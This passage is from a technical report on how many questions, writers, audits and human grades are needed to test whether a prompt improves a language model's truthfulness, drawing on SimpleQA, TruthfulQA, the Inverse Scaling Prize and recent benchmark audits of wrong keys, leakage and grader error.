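In Nangia and colleagues' expert protocol, workers who reached the final round had earned about $120 each during training, and each question after that cost $1.75. With ρ = 0.1, the best number of questions per writer is 25, as in the example. The 1,000 questions would cost $6,550, not counting any checking of answers. The same money would buy five questions from each of 51 writers, equivalent to about 182 independent ones, or 100 questions from each of 22 writers, equivalent to about 204. If writers had to research the answers and each question cost $5, the best number would be about 15 per writer.

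The correlation has to be estimated from the pilot, which will not measure it well. If the true correlation is 0.1, a pilot with ten questions from each of 20 writers would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.06, so the estimate could easily be 0 or 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 questions from 40 writers are only as informative as 172 independent questions. The same pilot would measure d much better, to within about 6 points.

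Detecting a 6-point gain at d = 20% takes 430 independent questions. If each writer contributes 25 questions and the correlation is 0.1, the tester needs about 1,460 questions from nearly 60 writers. If the checks remove a fifth of the submissions, the tester has to order about 1,830.

### SimpleQA: two people for every answer

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators, called AI trainers, wrote and checked the questions.

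Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change. For example, writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. They had to ask which city or which company instead. They also supplied a link to a web page that supported the answer.

Before submitting a question, the writer graded four answers to it from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was incorrect, the writer had to start again with a new question.

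A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if the second trainer thought it had more than one answer or that the answer might change. They also required sources from at least two websites, which makes it less likely that both trainers copied the same mistake.

To estimate how many errors remained, they had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues examined each one:

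- In 15 cases the grader was mistaken and the third trainer was right.
- In 13 cases the third trainer had given an incomplete answer or misread a source.
- In the other 28 cases the fault lay with the question or its answer key.

The faults were mostly ambiguous questions, conflicting reputable sources, and questions with more than one right answer. Wei and colleagues estimate the error rate at around 3%. The 95% interval for 28 out of 1,000 is 1.9% to 4.0%, but the true rate may be higher, because this check misses any mistake that all three trainers made.

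### What SimpleQA Verified removed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Few of the removals had anything to do with wrong answers:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Very similar to another question | 431 |
| Source website restricts use of its pages by AI developers | 809 |
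| Too many questions with the same kind of answer or topic | 637 |
| Ambiguous, or sources gave conflicting answers | 145 |
| Three leading models all answered correctly | 73 |

Half of the removals were for redundancy. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded, and many of them look like the work of a single writer. If the correlation between them is 0.1, they carry about as much information as nine independent questions, but they make up 2.7% of the score. A prompt that got a model to answer "I don't know" to these questions could raise its truthfulness score by up to 2.7 points, and the gain would look highly significant.

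OpenAI's release does not identify the writers, so nobody can cluster standard errors by writer. Someone testing a prompt on the original set could cluster questions by source page instead. That might be better than using the shorter version, because cutting the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 raises the smallest detectable difference from 1.9 to 3.9 points if the questions are independent and d is 20%. The clusters reduce the original set's advantage by an unknown amount.

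The 145 questions with conflicting or ambiguous answers were 12% of the 1,218 that had reached that stage, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. The two figures measure somewhat different things. For example, Haas and colleagues dropped a numerical question if a source differed from the key by more than 5%, which doesn't prove the key was wrong. Their method of choosing questions may also have raised the figure. When they had to pick one question from a group, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, and a question with a wrong key is very likely to meet that condition.

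### Keeping only the questions that models fail

*TruthfulQA*, SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified all used models' failures to select questions. So did *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which filtered its questions about popular subjects to keep the challenging ones. The practice is appealing because questions that a model always gets right can't show whether a prompt helps.

Suppose that in ordinary use, a model answers 90% of questions correctly every time and has a 50% chance of answering each of the rest correctly, so it is wrong 5% of the time overall. The tester puts each draft question to the model four times and, as in SimpleQA, keeps it if at least one answer is wrong. This removes all the easy questions and keeps 15 in 16 of the hard ones, so the model is wrong 50% of the time on the finished benchmark.

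Suppose that a new prompt raises the model's chance on hard questions from 50% to 60%. The gain is 10 points on the benchmark but only 1 point in ordinary use. Answers to the hard questions are so random that d is 50% on the benchmark and 5% in ordinary use. Detecting the improvement takes about 380 filtered questions or 3,900 ordinary ones.

The writers still have to produce about 4,100 drafts to get those 380 questions, unless they learn to aim for hard ones. The filter mainly reduces the work in later steps, because people need to check only the questions it keeps.

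The filter also hides any errors the new prompt introduces on easy questions. If the prompt makes the model get 2% of those questions wrong, accuracy in ordinary use falls by 0.8 points, but the benchmark still shows a gain of 10 points. A tester can detect this by also running both prompts on a random sample of the rejected questions. Weighting the results from the accepted and rejected questions by their shares of the drafts then gives the effect across all draft questions. That estimate applies to ordinary use only if the drafts resemble the questions people ask.

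Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 3% of 10,000 drafts have a wrong key, nearly all 300 will pass the filter, because the model's correct answers count as failures. Only about 910 of the 9,700 questions with correct keys will pass. A quarter of the filtered set would have a wrong key, so the independent answering has to come after the filter, as it did for SimpleQA.

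A filter can also be unfair to the models used in it. Wei and colleagues checked whether SimpleQA was hard for another company's models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. That is reassuring, but Claude also declined to answer far more often, and it was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o.

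SimpleQA Verified gives stronger grounds for concern. Haas and colleagues compared 13 models' scores on the old and new versions, using a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the new version, by 3.5 to 4.4 points, and only o4-mini scored significantly higher. The filter used three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of the two Claude models that lost points. The newer Gemini models show no such loss, so a bias against the filter's models and their relatives is a plausible but unproven explanation.

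A tester who filters questions with another model to avoid favouring the new prompt should choose one from a different model family. The tester should also rerun the old prompt after filtering, rather than reuse the answers used to decide which questions to keep.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize: test sets by open contest

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest that invited the public to submit whole test sets for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The Association for Computational Linguistics' *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* gave repeating common misconceptions as one possible task and asked for at least 300 examples per task. The organizers' later report, *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), adds that they recommended about 1,000.

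The organizers based both numbers on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model predicts the missing end of a passage. They estimated how many examples it took to see GPT-3 models improve clearly with size. The largest of those models has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so their scores differ far more than one model's scores usually do under two prompts. The contest's minimum is therefore a poor guide for testing a prompt. At d = 20%, a test with 300 independent questions can detect a difference of about 7.1 points, and one with 1,000 can detect a difference of about 3.9.

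The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, but no first or second prizes. The winning sets had between 300 and 20,897 examples. Because a task with its labels switched would almost certainly appear to show inverse scaling, the organizers paid people to answer a random sample of at least 50 examples from each set. Their answers matched the submitted labels 98% to 100% of the time. Even if all the answers in a sample of 50 match, up to about 6% of the set's labels could plausibly be wrong, so this check could catch a badly labelled set but not one with only a few wrong labels.

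Even the winning sets had flaws that the label check did not expose:

- One set tests a rule of logic with 1,236 examples, and the right answer to every one is "Yes". Models mostly scored either 0% or 100%, so the whole set gave little more information than a single question. Up to 10% of its examples also contained grammatical errors, though removing them hardly changed the results.
- Another asks for a sequence that ends "unexpectedly" without defining the word.
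- A third asks for a quotation with an altered ending. A model might choose the first word of the familiar ending but intend to continue it in a new way, and the scoring would still count this as a failure.

Two of the organizers' precautions would suit a test of a prompt. They ran the submissions on private models, in case contestants had picked examples to suit the public ones. Reviewers also considered whether the effect would reappear if someone rebuilt the set from its description. A tester can check this by having a second group write questions from the same definition of the population. If a prompt helps on only one group's questions, the gain probably depends on how that group wrote them.

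### Questions and answers from language models

Language models now help with most of these steps. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to flag questions that broke the rules, correct grammar and decide whether two trainers' answers matched. People still supplied the facts. Haas and colleagues used models with web search to find questions with conflicting sources, then corrected or removed those questions.

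Writers and checkers cause problems when they use a chatbot without saying so. The copied justifications in Nangia and colleagues' trial, which predates ChatGPT, suggest that workers readily take shortcuts when nothing rewards extra effort. Many of the copies were recognizable by their repetition and broken English. Chatbot text is fluent and easy to vary, so the same inspection might miss it.

The writer's and checker's answers are also less independent if both ask the same chatbot, because it may give them the same false answer. With the 10% error rate from the earlier example, the share of wrong keys could be from 0.4% to 10%, depending on how often both get the same false answer. Requiring a link helps only if someone opens it and confirms that the page supports the answer.

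Filtering by model failure can make this worse by favouring invented facts. Suppose a writer takes both the question and the answer from a chatbot. If the model reliably gives the correct answer, all four of its test answers will match the key, and the filter will reject the question. If the model invented the answer, it will probably give a different one next time, and the question will pass.

Testers can also openly use a model or a simple program to generate questions. One winning set in the Inverse Scaling Prize took existing multiple-choice questions and added "not" after the word "is", which reversed the right answer. The phrasing was sometimes odd, but people agreed with the labels 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues also cite Perez and colleagues (2022), whose model-written tests helped show that training on human preferences had introduced political bias into a model's answers.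 Generated questions can therefore clearly reveal some effects, particularly when the right answer follows from a rule or the test concerns opinions, but truthfulness questions about the world still need a source outside the model.

Generated questions cost almost nothing, so a tester can easily have 10,000 of them. But if one model wrote them all from one set of instructions, they form a single cluster, and no statistical analysis can show how the result would change with a different writer. If 100 templates each produced 100 questions, and results on questions from the same template had a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 questions would give about as much precision as 920 independent ones. Only more templates, source documents or human writers could raise that number much.

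## Audits: errors in answer keys and graders

Researchers keep finding errors in published benchmarks that were missed when the questions were written. Wrong answer keys, questions that give away the answer, and unreliable graders each distort a comparison of two prompts, and testers can often estimate by how much.

### How TruthfulQA's authors checked their key

Lin and colleagues asked two outsiders to test their questions and reference answers. The first chose between one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 random questions, and disagreed with the key on 7. The second answered 250 random questions using the internet, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false.

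Both people spent less than two minutes per question, and Lin and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to haste. They consider 3 or 4 of the first person's 7 disagreements, and about a third of the second person's false answers, to be real disputes. They reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous. Without counting the improvement from rewording, they estimate that careful readers would dispute their verdicts on 2% to 6% of questions, and they doubt that anyone could get the rate below 0.5% with such informal questions.

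An audit also checks only a small sample of questions. The 95% interval is about 3% to 14% for 7 out of 100, and about 4% to 10% for 6% of 250. If only 3 or 4 of the first person's disagreements were real, the disputed share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Measuring an error rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 questions.

### Picking the right option without reading the question

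The multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA* originally put one true answer among several false ones. Two researchers examined 256 of these questions and found that simple rules often pick out the true answer. The two rules are to choose the odd one out and to reject any answer that implies another, since only one answer can be right. For example, a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" has one option about smoking weed and another about smoking marijuana, so both must be wrong.

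Together, the two rules could in theory get 79.6% of the questions right, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. The researchers' program, which had a language model apply the rules without seeing the questions, got 66.6%.

The *TruthfulQA* team responded with a version that has only two options, one true and one false. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, they argue that past scores are probably still valid. If models had exploited the extra options, the models should have done better on the old version, but nearly all of them did better on the new one.

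That argument rules out only heavy use of the two rules. A model that doesn't know the answer has a 50% chance of guessing it on the new version, which has two options, but only about a 22% chance on the old one. It could therefore apply the rules to nearly half of the questions it doesn't know and still score no higher on the old version than on the new one.

The new version has shortcuts too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) got 68.9% with a much simpler classifier that uses only six features of an answer's style, such as its length and how much it hedges. Negation mattered most, and according to their project page, 25% of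 the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones.

These results show that shortcuts exist, but they don't show whether models use them when they can read the question. If a model uses them equally under both prompts, much of the effect cancels in a paired comparison. The comparison can mislead if a prompt changes how the model chooses when it is unsure.

An instruction to beware of common myths, for instance, might make the model favour answers that begin with "No". Suppose a model knows none of the answers and guesses. If it starts choosing the answer that opens with a negation whenever only one of the two does, its score rises by half the difference between 25% and 6%, or 9.5 points, even though it still knows none of the answers.

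Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that most reinforced these patterns. Their classifier does little better than chance on the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, but the smaller test raises the smallest detectable difference from 4.4 to 5.7 points at d = 20%. They also built a set of 131 questions in which the false answer is the one with the negation, the hedging or the extra length. Running both prompts on such a set is a useful check, because a prompt that merely favours "No" will do worse there. Asking for free-form answers avoids the problem but requires a grader.

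### Questions that leak into training data

Companies train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include public benchmarks. The original files may be in a code repository, and papers, blog posts and forum threads quote individual questions with their answers. A model trained on a question often enough may reproduce the reference answer, and a model with a search tool may find it online.

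Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and had a language model judge whether the results contained them. The method found 47% of *TruthfulQA*'s questions online. It agreed with manual checks on 71% of 229 questions drawn from several benchmarks. About 86% of its positive results were correct, but it missed many questions that people could find, so 47% may be an underestimate.

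Models tended to score higher on the leaked questions. That fits memorization, although leaked questions might also be easier.

A memorized question is useless for comparing prompts if the model recites the answer under both. Suppose a prompt gains 6 points on fresh questions, with d = 20%, but the model has memorized 47% of the benchmark. The gain shrinks to 3.2 points and d to 10.6%, so the number of questions needed rises from 430 to about 810. This example is pessimistic because a model won't have memorized everything that is online.

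Leakage can also bias the comparison between prompts if one prompt makes the model more likely to recite memorized answers. Lin and colleagues' "helpful" prompt appears in the same paper as many of their questions, so a recent model might associate the two. New questions that the tester keeps private are the best protection.

Wrong keys can help expose leakage, because knowledge of the subject wouldn't lead a model to agree with them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) measured how often models chose the reference answer on questions whose keys appeared to be wrong. One reward model, which scores other models' answers, did so 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider accidental training on the benchmark a plausible cause, but say excessive tuning towards it could produce the same pattern.

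### Wrong keys in other benchmarks

*Jais 3* cites a 2021 estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. Recent audits have found higher rates in several benchmarks.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks, removing questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete and correcting wrong answers. They removed or corrected 30 of 200 questions (15%) from TabFact, one of the benchmarks in Akpinar and colleagues' persona experiment, and 30 of 300 (10%) from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, but only 2 of 270 from MMLU's high-school mathematics. Bad questions were far more common than wrong answers.

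Difficult benchmarks can have more errors because few people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted only 668 as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. The revisions covered question texts and worked solutions as well as final answers, so the number of wrong keys is smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision.

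In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 medical calculation questions (26.6%) as likely errors. Reviewers agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they checked, but a sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 59%. Some of the flagged questions had no valid answer, and the model should have said so. A prompt that led it to do this would lose points under the original key.

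#### Why audits give different rates

Most auditors look first at questions where strong models disagree with the key. This finds errors efficiently but doesn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of 612 medical questions, of which 125 (20%) had a wrong, outdated or otherwise doubtful key. However, 552 of the 612 were selected because all twelve models had missed them or the four best models disagreed. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark about long documents, acknowledges the same limit. Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong, so the overall error rate is still unknown.

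Such audits can also miss errors. Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question only if at least one model disagreed with the key, so they would have missed any wrong answer in the key that every model agreed with. This is a serious gap for truthfulness questions, which often concern popular myths.

The number of errors found also depends on the auditor. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one language model confirmed 191 errors in a set of human judgements about which of two replies was better. At least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. Such judgements are more subjective than answers to factual questions, which probably explains part of the fivefold difference.

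Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to find wrong keys. More capable models normally agree with the key more often. For each question, they fitted one curve in which the most capable models agree with the key and another in which they disagree, and flagged the question if the second fitted better. According to another language model, 81% of the 874 flagged questions had a wrong key or no single best answer, as did 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged questions. These figures imply that 6% to 7% of all the questions were faulty and that the method missed nearly half of the faulty ones.

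Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, also used patterns in models' answers to direct experts to suspicious questions. Up to 84% of the questions they sent for review were faulty. A tester can use both approaches, checking a random sample to estimate the error rate and using models' disagreements to find other questions to repair.

### What a wrong key does to a comparison of prompts

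On a question with two options, a wrong key reverses the result. If the new prompt corrects the model's answer, the score goes down instead of up. Let w be the share of questions with a wrong key and δ the true gain. If the prompt helps equally on questions with right and wrong keys, the measured gain is

(1 − w)δ − wδ = (1 − 2w)δ.

At w = 7%, the factor is 0.86, so a true gain of 6 points appears as 5.2. The share of discordant questions doesn't change, because a reversed result is still discordant. The number of questions needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/0.86², an increase of about 35%, from 430 to 580.

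Errors in the key often do less damage when answers are free-form. If the key gives an obscure wrong date, the model will be marked wrong under both prompts, so the question adds nothing to the measured gain. The gain is then multiplied by 0.93 instead of 0.86. But if the key repeats a popular myth, the model gets credit for repeating it too, and the measured gain shrinks as much as it does with two options.

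Wrong keys do more harm when the model is nearly always right. Suppose a model answers 99% of two-option questions correctly, but 3% of the keys are wrong. Its measured score is about 96%, and three quarters of its apparent errors are errors in the key. A prompt that removes 15% of the model's real errors raises its true accuracy by only 0.15 points. If d is half the true error rate, as in the earlier examples, detecting that gain takes nearly 20,000 questions. A tester who assumed that all the apparent errors were the model's would have planned for 4,300.

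Vendrow and colleagues found that bad questions or wrong answer keys accounted for more than half of models' failures on most of the benchmarks they examined. Anyone who tests a prompt on a benchmark where the model already scores above 90% should read the remaining failures before calculating a sample size.

#### Checking only the discordant questions

In a two-option test, a tester needs to recheck the keys only for the discordant questions, because correcting a key never makes the two prompts' results differ on a question where they were the same. A test with 430 questions and d = 20% has about 86 discordant questions, which one person could check in a day or two.

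With free-form answers, the tester should also check questions where the model gave two different answers and the grader marked both wrong, because one of them may be right.

The person checking must not know which prompt produced each answer. A tester who looks for wrong answer keys only where the new prompt lost points will find some, and every correction will favour the new prompt. Removing "unfair" questions after seeing the results creates the same bias.

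Some errors affect all the compared scores in much the same way. In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 doubtful questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. But a stable ranking of twelve models is weak evidence that a 2-point difference between two prompts would remain after the same correction.

### How reliable TruthfulQA's grader is

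Lin and colleagues graded answers by hand, giving each one of 13 labels, such as "mostly true", "qualified truth" or "qualified lie". They then converted the labels to scores using a table fixed in advance. Under these rules, adding "I'm not sure, but" to a falsehood doesn't make it truthful.

Because human grading was slow, Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters to classify answers as true or false. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had already graded. To test it on unfamiliar models, they left one model family out of the training data and had it grade that family's answers. They report that it agreed with people 90% to 96% of the time.

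Agreement varied more between prompts. For the largest GPT-3, it ranged from 79.8% with the prompt that imitates a blog post to 96.2% with the default prompt. Overall agreement can also overstate how well a grader tells true answers from false ones. People judged 79.6% of the answers under the default prompt to be false, so a grader that called every answer false would have agreed with them 79.6% of the time.

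Two other measures are more informative. Sensitivity is the share of truthful answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of false answers that it catches. Lin and colleagues don't give either for each prompt, but both follow from the agreement rate and the two totals, provided that the same version of the grader produced them:

| Prompt | Truthful, graded by people | Truthful, graded by the model | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
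|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 20.6% | 96.2% | 91% | 97% |
| None | 28.9% | 27.3% | 87.6% | 76% | 92% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 49.1% | 88.7% | 90% | 88% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 40.5% | 79.8% | 78% | 81% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 57.2% | 95.1% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 12.2% | 93.6% | 73% | 97% |

For the blog-post prompt, for example, the grader disagreed with people on 20.2% of the answers, and its estimate of the share that were truthful was 4.8 percentage points too high. It must therefore have passed false answers in 12.5% of all cases and failed truthful ones in 7.7%.

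The totals in the table are closer than the agreement rates suggest because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With the grader, the helpful prompt's gain over the default is 36.6 points instead of 37.7.

### Constant grader error shrinks the gain

Suppose the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity under both prompts. If a share p of the answers is truthful, the share it passes is

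p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the truthful answers that it passes, and the second is the false ones that it misses. Subtracting this expression for one prompt from the same expression for the other gives

measured gain = true gain × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With both at 90%, the factor is 0.8. In the running example, the grader would turn 60% into 58% and 66% into 62.8%, shrinking the gain from 6 points to 4.8. Detecting the smaller gain takes at least 1.56 (1/0.8²) times as many questions, or about 670 instead of 430.

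That is a minimum because the grader's errors also create discordant questions. If the grader errs independently on the two answers to each question, it will give different verdicts on 18% of the questions where the verdicts should match. The share of discordant questions then rises from 20% to about 31%, and the test needs about 1,040 questions. The number needed will often be between the minimum and 1,040, because the model may give nearly the same answer under both prompts, and the grader will then tend to make the same mistake on both.

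Giving the grader the reference answer can reduce these errors. Chandak and colleagues measured how well automatic graders agreed with the correct verdicts on mathematics questions, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A much smaller model scored 0.97 with the reference answer.

Those figures are probably optimistic for truthfulness, because mathematical answers are easier to match than statements about health or law. But Lin and colleagues found that about 80% of the answers they graded closely matched a true or false reference answer, which suggests that the approach would work for most *TruthfulQA* questions. It can't help where the reference answer is wrong.

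### When the prompt changes the grader's error rate

If the error rate is the same with and without the prompt, errors make a real gain look smaller but can't produce a gain where there is none. But a prompt that changes the style of the answers can also change how often the grader makes mistakes, and then it may appear to help even if the answers are no more truthful.

*TruthfulQA*'s automatic grader overstated the gain from the blog-post prompt. The prompt raised truthfulness over the default by 15.3 points according to the human grades, but by 19.9 points according to the automatic grades. On the blog-post answers, the automatic truthfulness score was 4.8 points higher than the human one. The grader wrongly passed about 102 of these answers and wrongly failed about 63, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar statistic 9.2, P about 0.002).

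The blog-post answers were longer, and Lin and colleagues report that the grader does poorly on answers of several sentences, especially those that contain qualifications or mix true and false statements. The grader marked one answer false because its first sentence named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, even though the answer then said this was a joke and gave the Atlantic salmon as the real answer.

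Suppose the blog-post prompt had not changed truthfulness at all, so that 20.4% of the answers were truthful as before. With the sensitivity and specificity from the table, the grader would still have passed

0.204 × 0.78 + 0.796 × 0.19 ≈ 31%

of them. Compared with the 20.6% it passed under the default prompt, this would look like a gain of nearly 11 points. At d = 20%, a test with 817 questions would give a 95% interval of about 8 to 14 points around this false gain, and more questions would only narrow it.

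Newer graders are better but still make errors. In Klem and Peters' study, GPT-4o overcounted sycophancy. The risk of error is especially high with truthfulness prompts because many ask for caution, detail or sources, which change an answer's style. Hiding the prompt from the grader helps a little, but the style can still affect the grade.

### Correcting the grader with human labels

To find out whether a prompt has changed the grader's error rate, people have to grade some of the answers themselves. Testers can use those grades in two main ways.

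The first method comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. The tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from the human-graded answers, then works backwards from the share q that the grader passed:

corrected share = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Error rates need to be estimated separately for each prompt. Correcting the blog-post score with the default prompt's error rates would raise it from 40.5% to about 43%, further from the human figure of 35.7%.

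The second method corrects the gain directly and goes by the name of prediction-powered inference. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of m questions. Have both people and the automatic grader judge the answers under each prompt.
2. For each of these questions, subtract the grader's difference score from the human one. The average is an estimate of the grader's bias in the comparison.
3. Run the grader alone on N further questions and calculate the gain.
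4. Add the average from step 2 to that gain.

The correction works even if the grader's error rate differs between the prompts, because step 2 measures the effect of that difference. Its precision depends on both parts of the test. The variance of the corrected gain is

V₁/N + V₂/m,

where V₁ is the variance of the grader's difference scores and V₂ is the variance of the corrections in step 2. Adding machine-graded questions reduces only the first term. If the grader makes mistakes independently at a rate of e per answer, V₂ is about 2e.

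A grader that is right 90% of the time therefore has a V₂ of about 0.2, as large as the variance of the human difference scores at d = 20%. Correcting its mistakes takes as much human work as running the whole test without it. A better version of the method gives the grader less weight when it is less reliable. The tester multiplies all the grader's difference scores by the number between 0 and 1 that minimizes the variance of the final result.

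The table shows how many questions people must grade to detect a true gain of 6 points with 80% power. It assumes that d is 20%, that the grader judges another 2,000 questions alone, and that its errors on the two answers are independent:

| Grader's accuracy | Human-graded questions, full weight | Human-graded questions, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 110 | 90 |
| 95% | 290 | 180 |
| 90% | 620 | 280 |
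| No automatic grader | 430 | 430 |

Each question has two answers to grade, so 180 questions require 360 human grades. Fewer are enough if the grader tends to repeat its mistakes on both answers. The table leaves out the small loss of precision from estimating the best weight. It also assumes that people grade correctly, so a careful tester would have two people grade some of the answers and measure how often they disagree.

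Researchers often check a grader against a few dozen human grades. That is enough to expose a very poor grader, but not to correct for its errors precisely enough to measure a small gain. For a gain of 2 points instead of 6, every number in the table must be nine times as large, and so must the number of machine-graded questions. Even with a grader that is right 95% of the time, people would have to judge the answers to about 1,600 questions.
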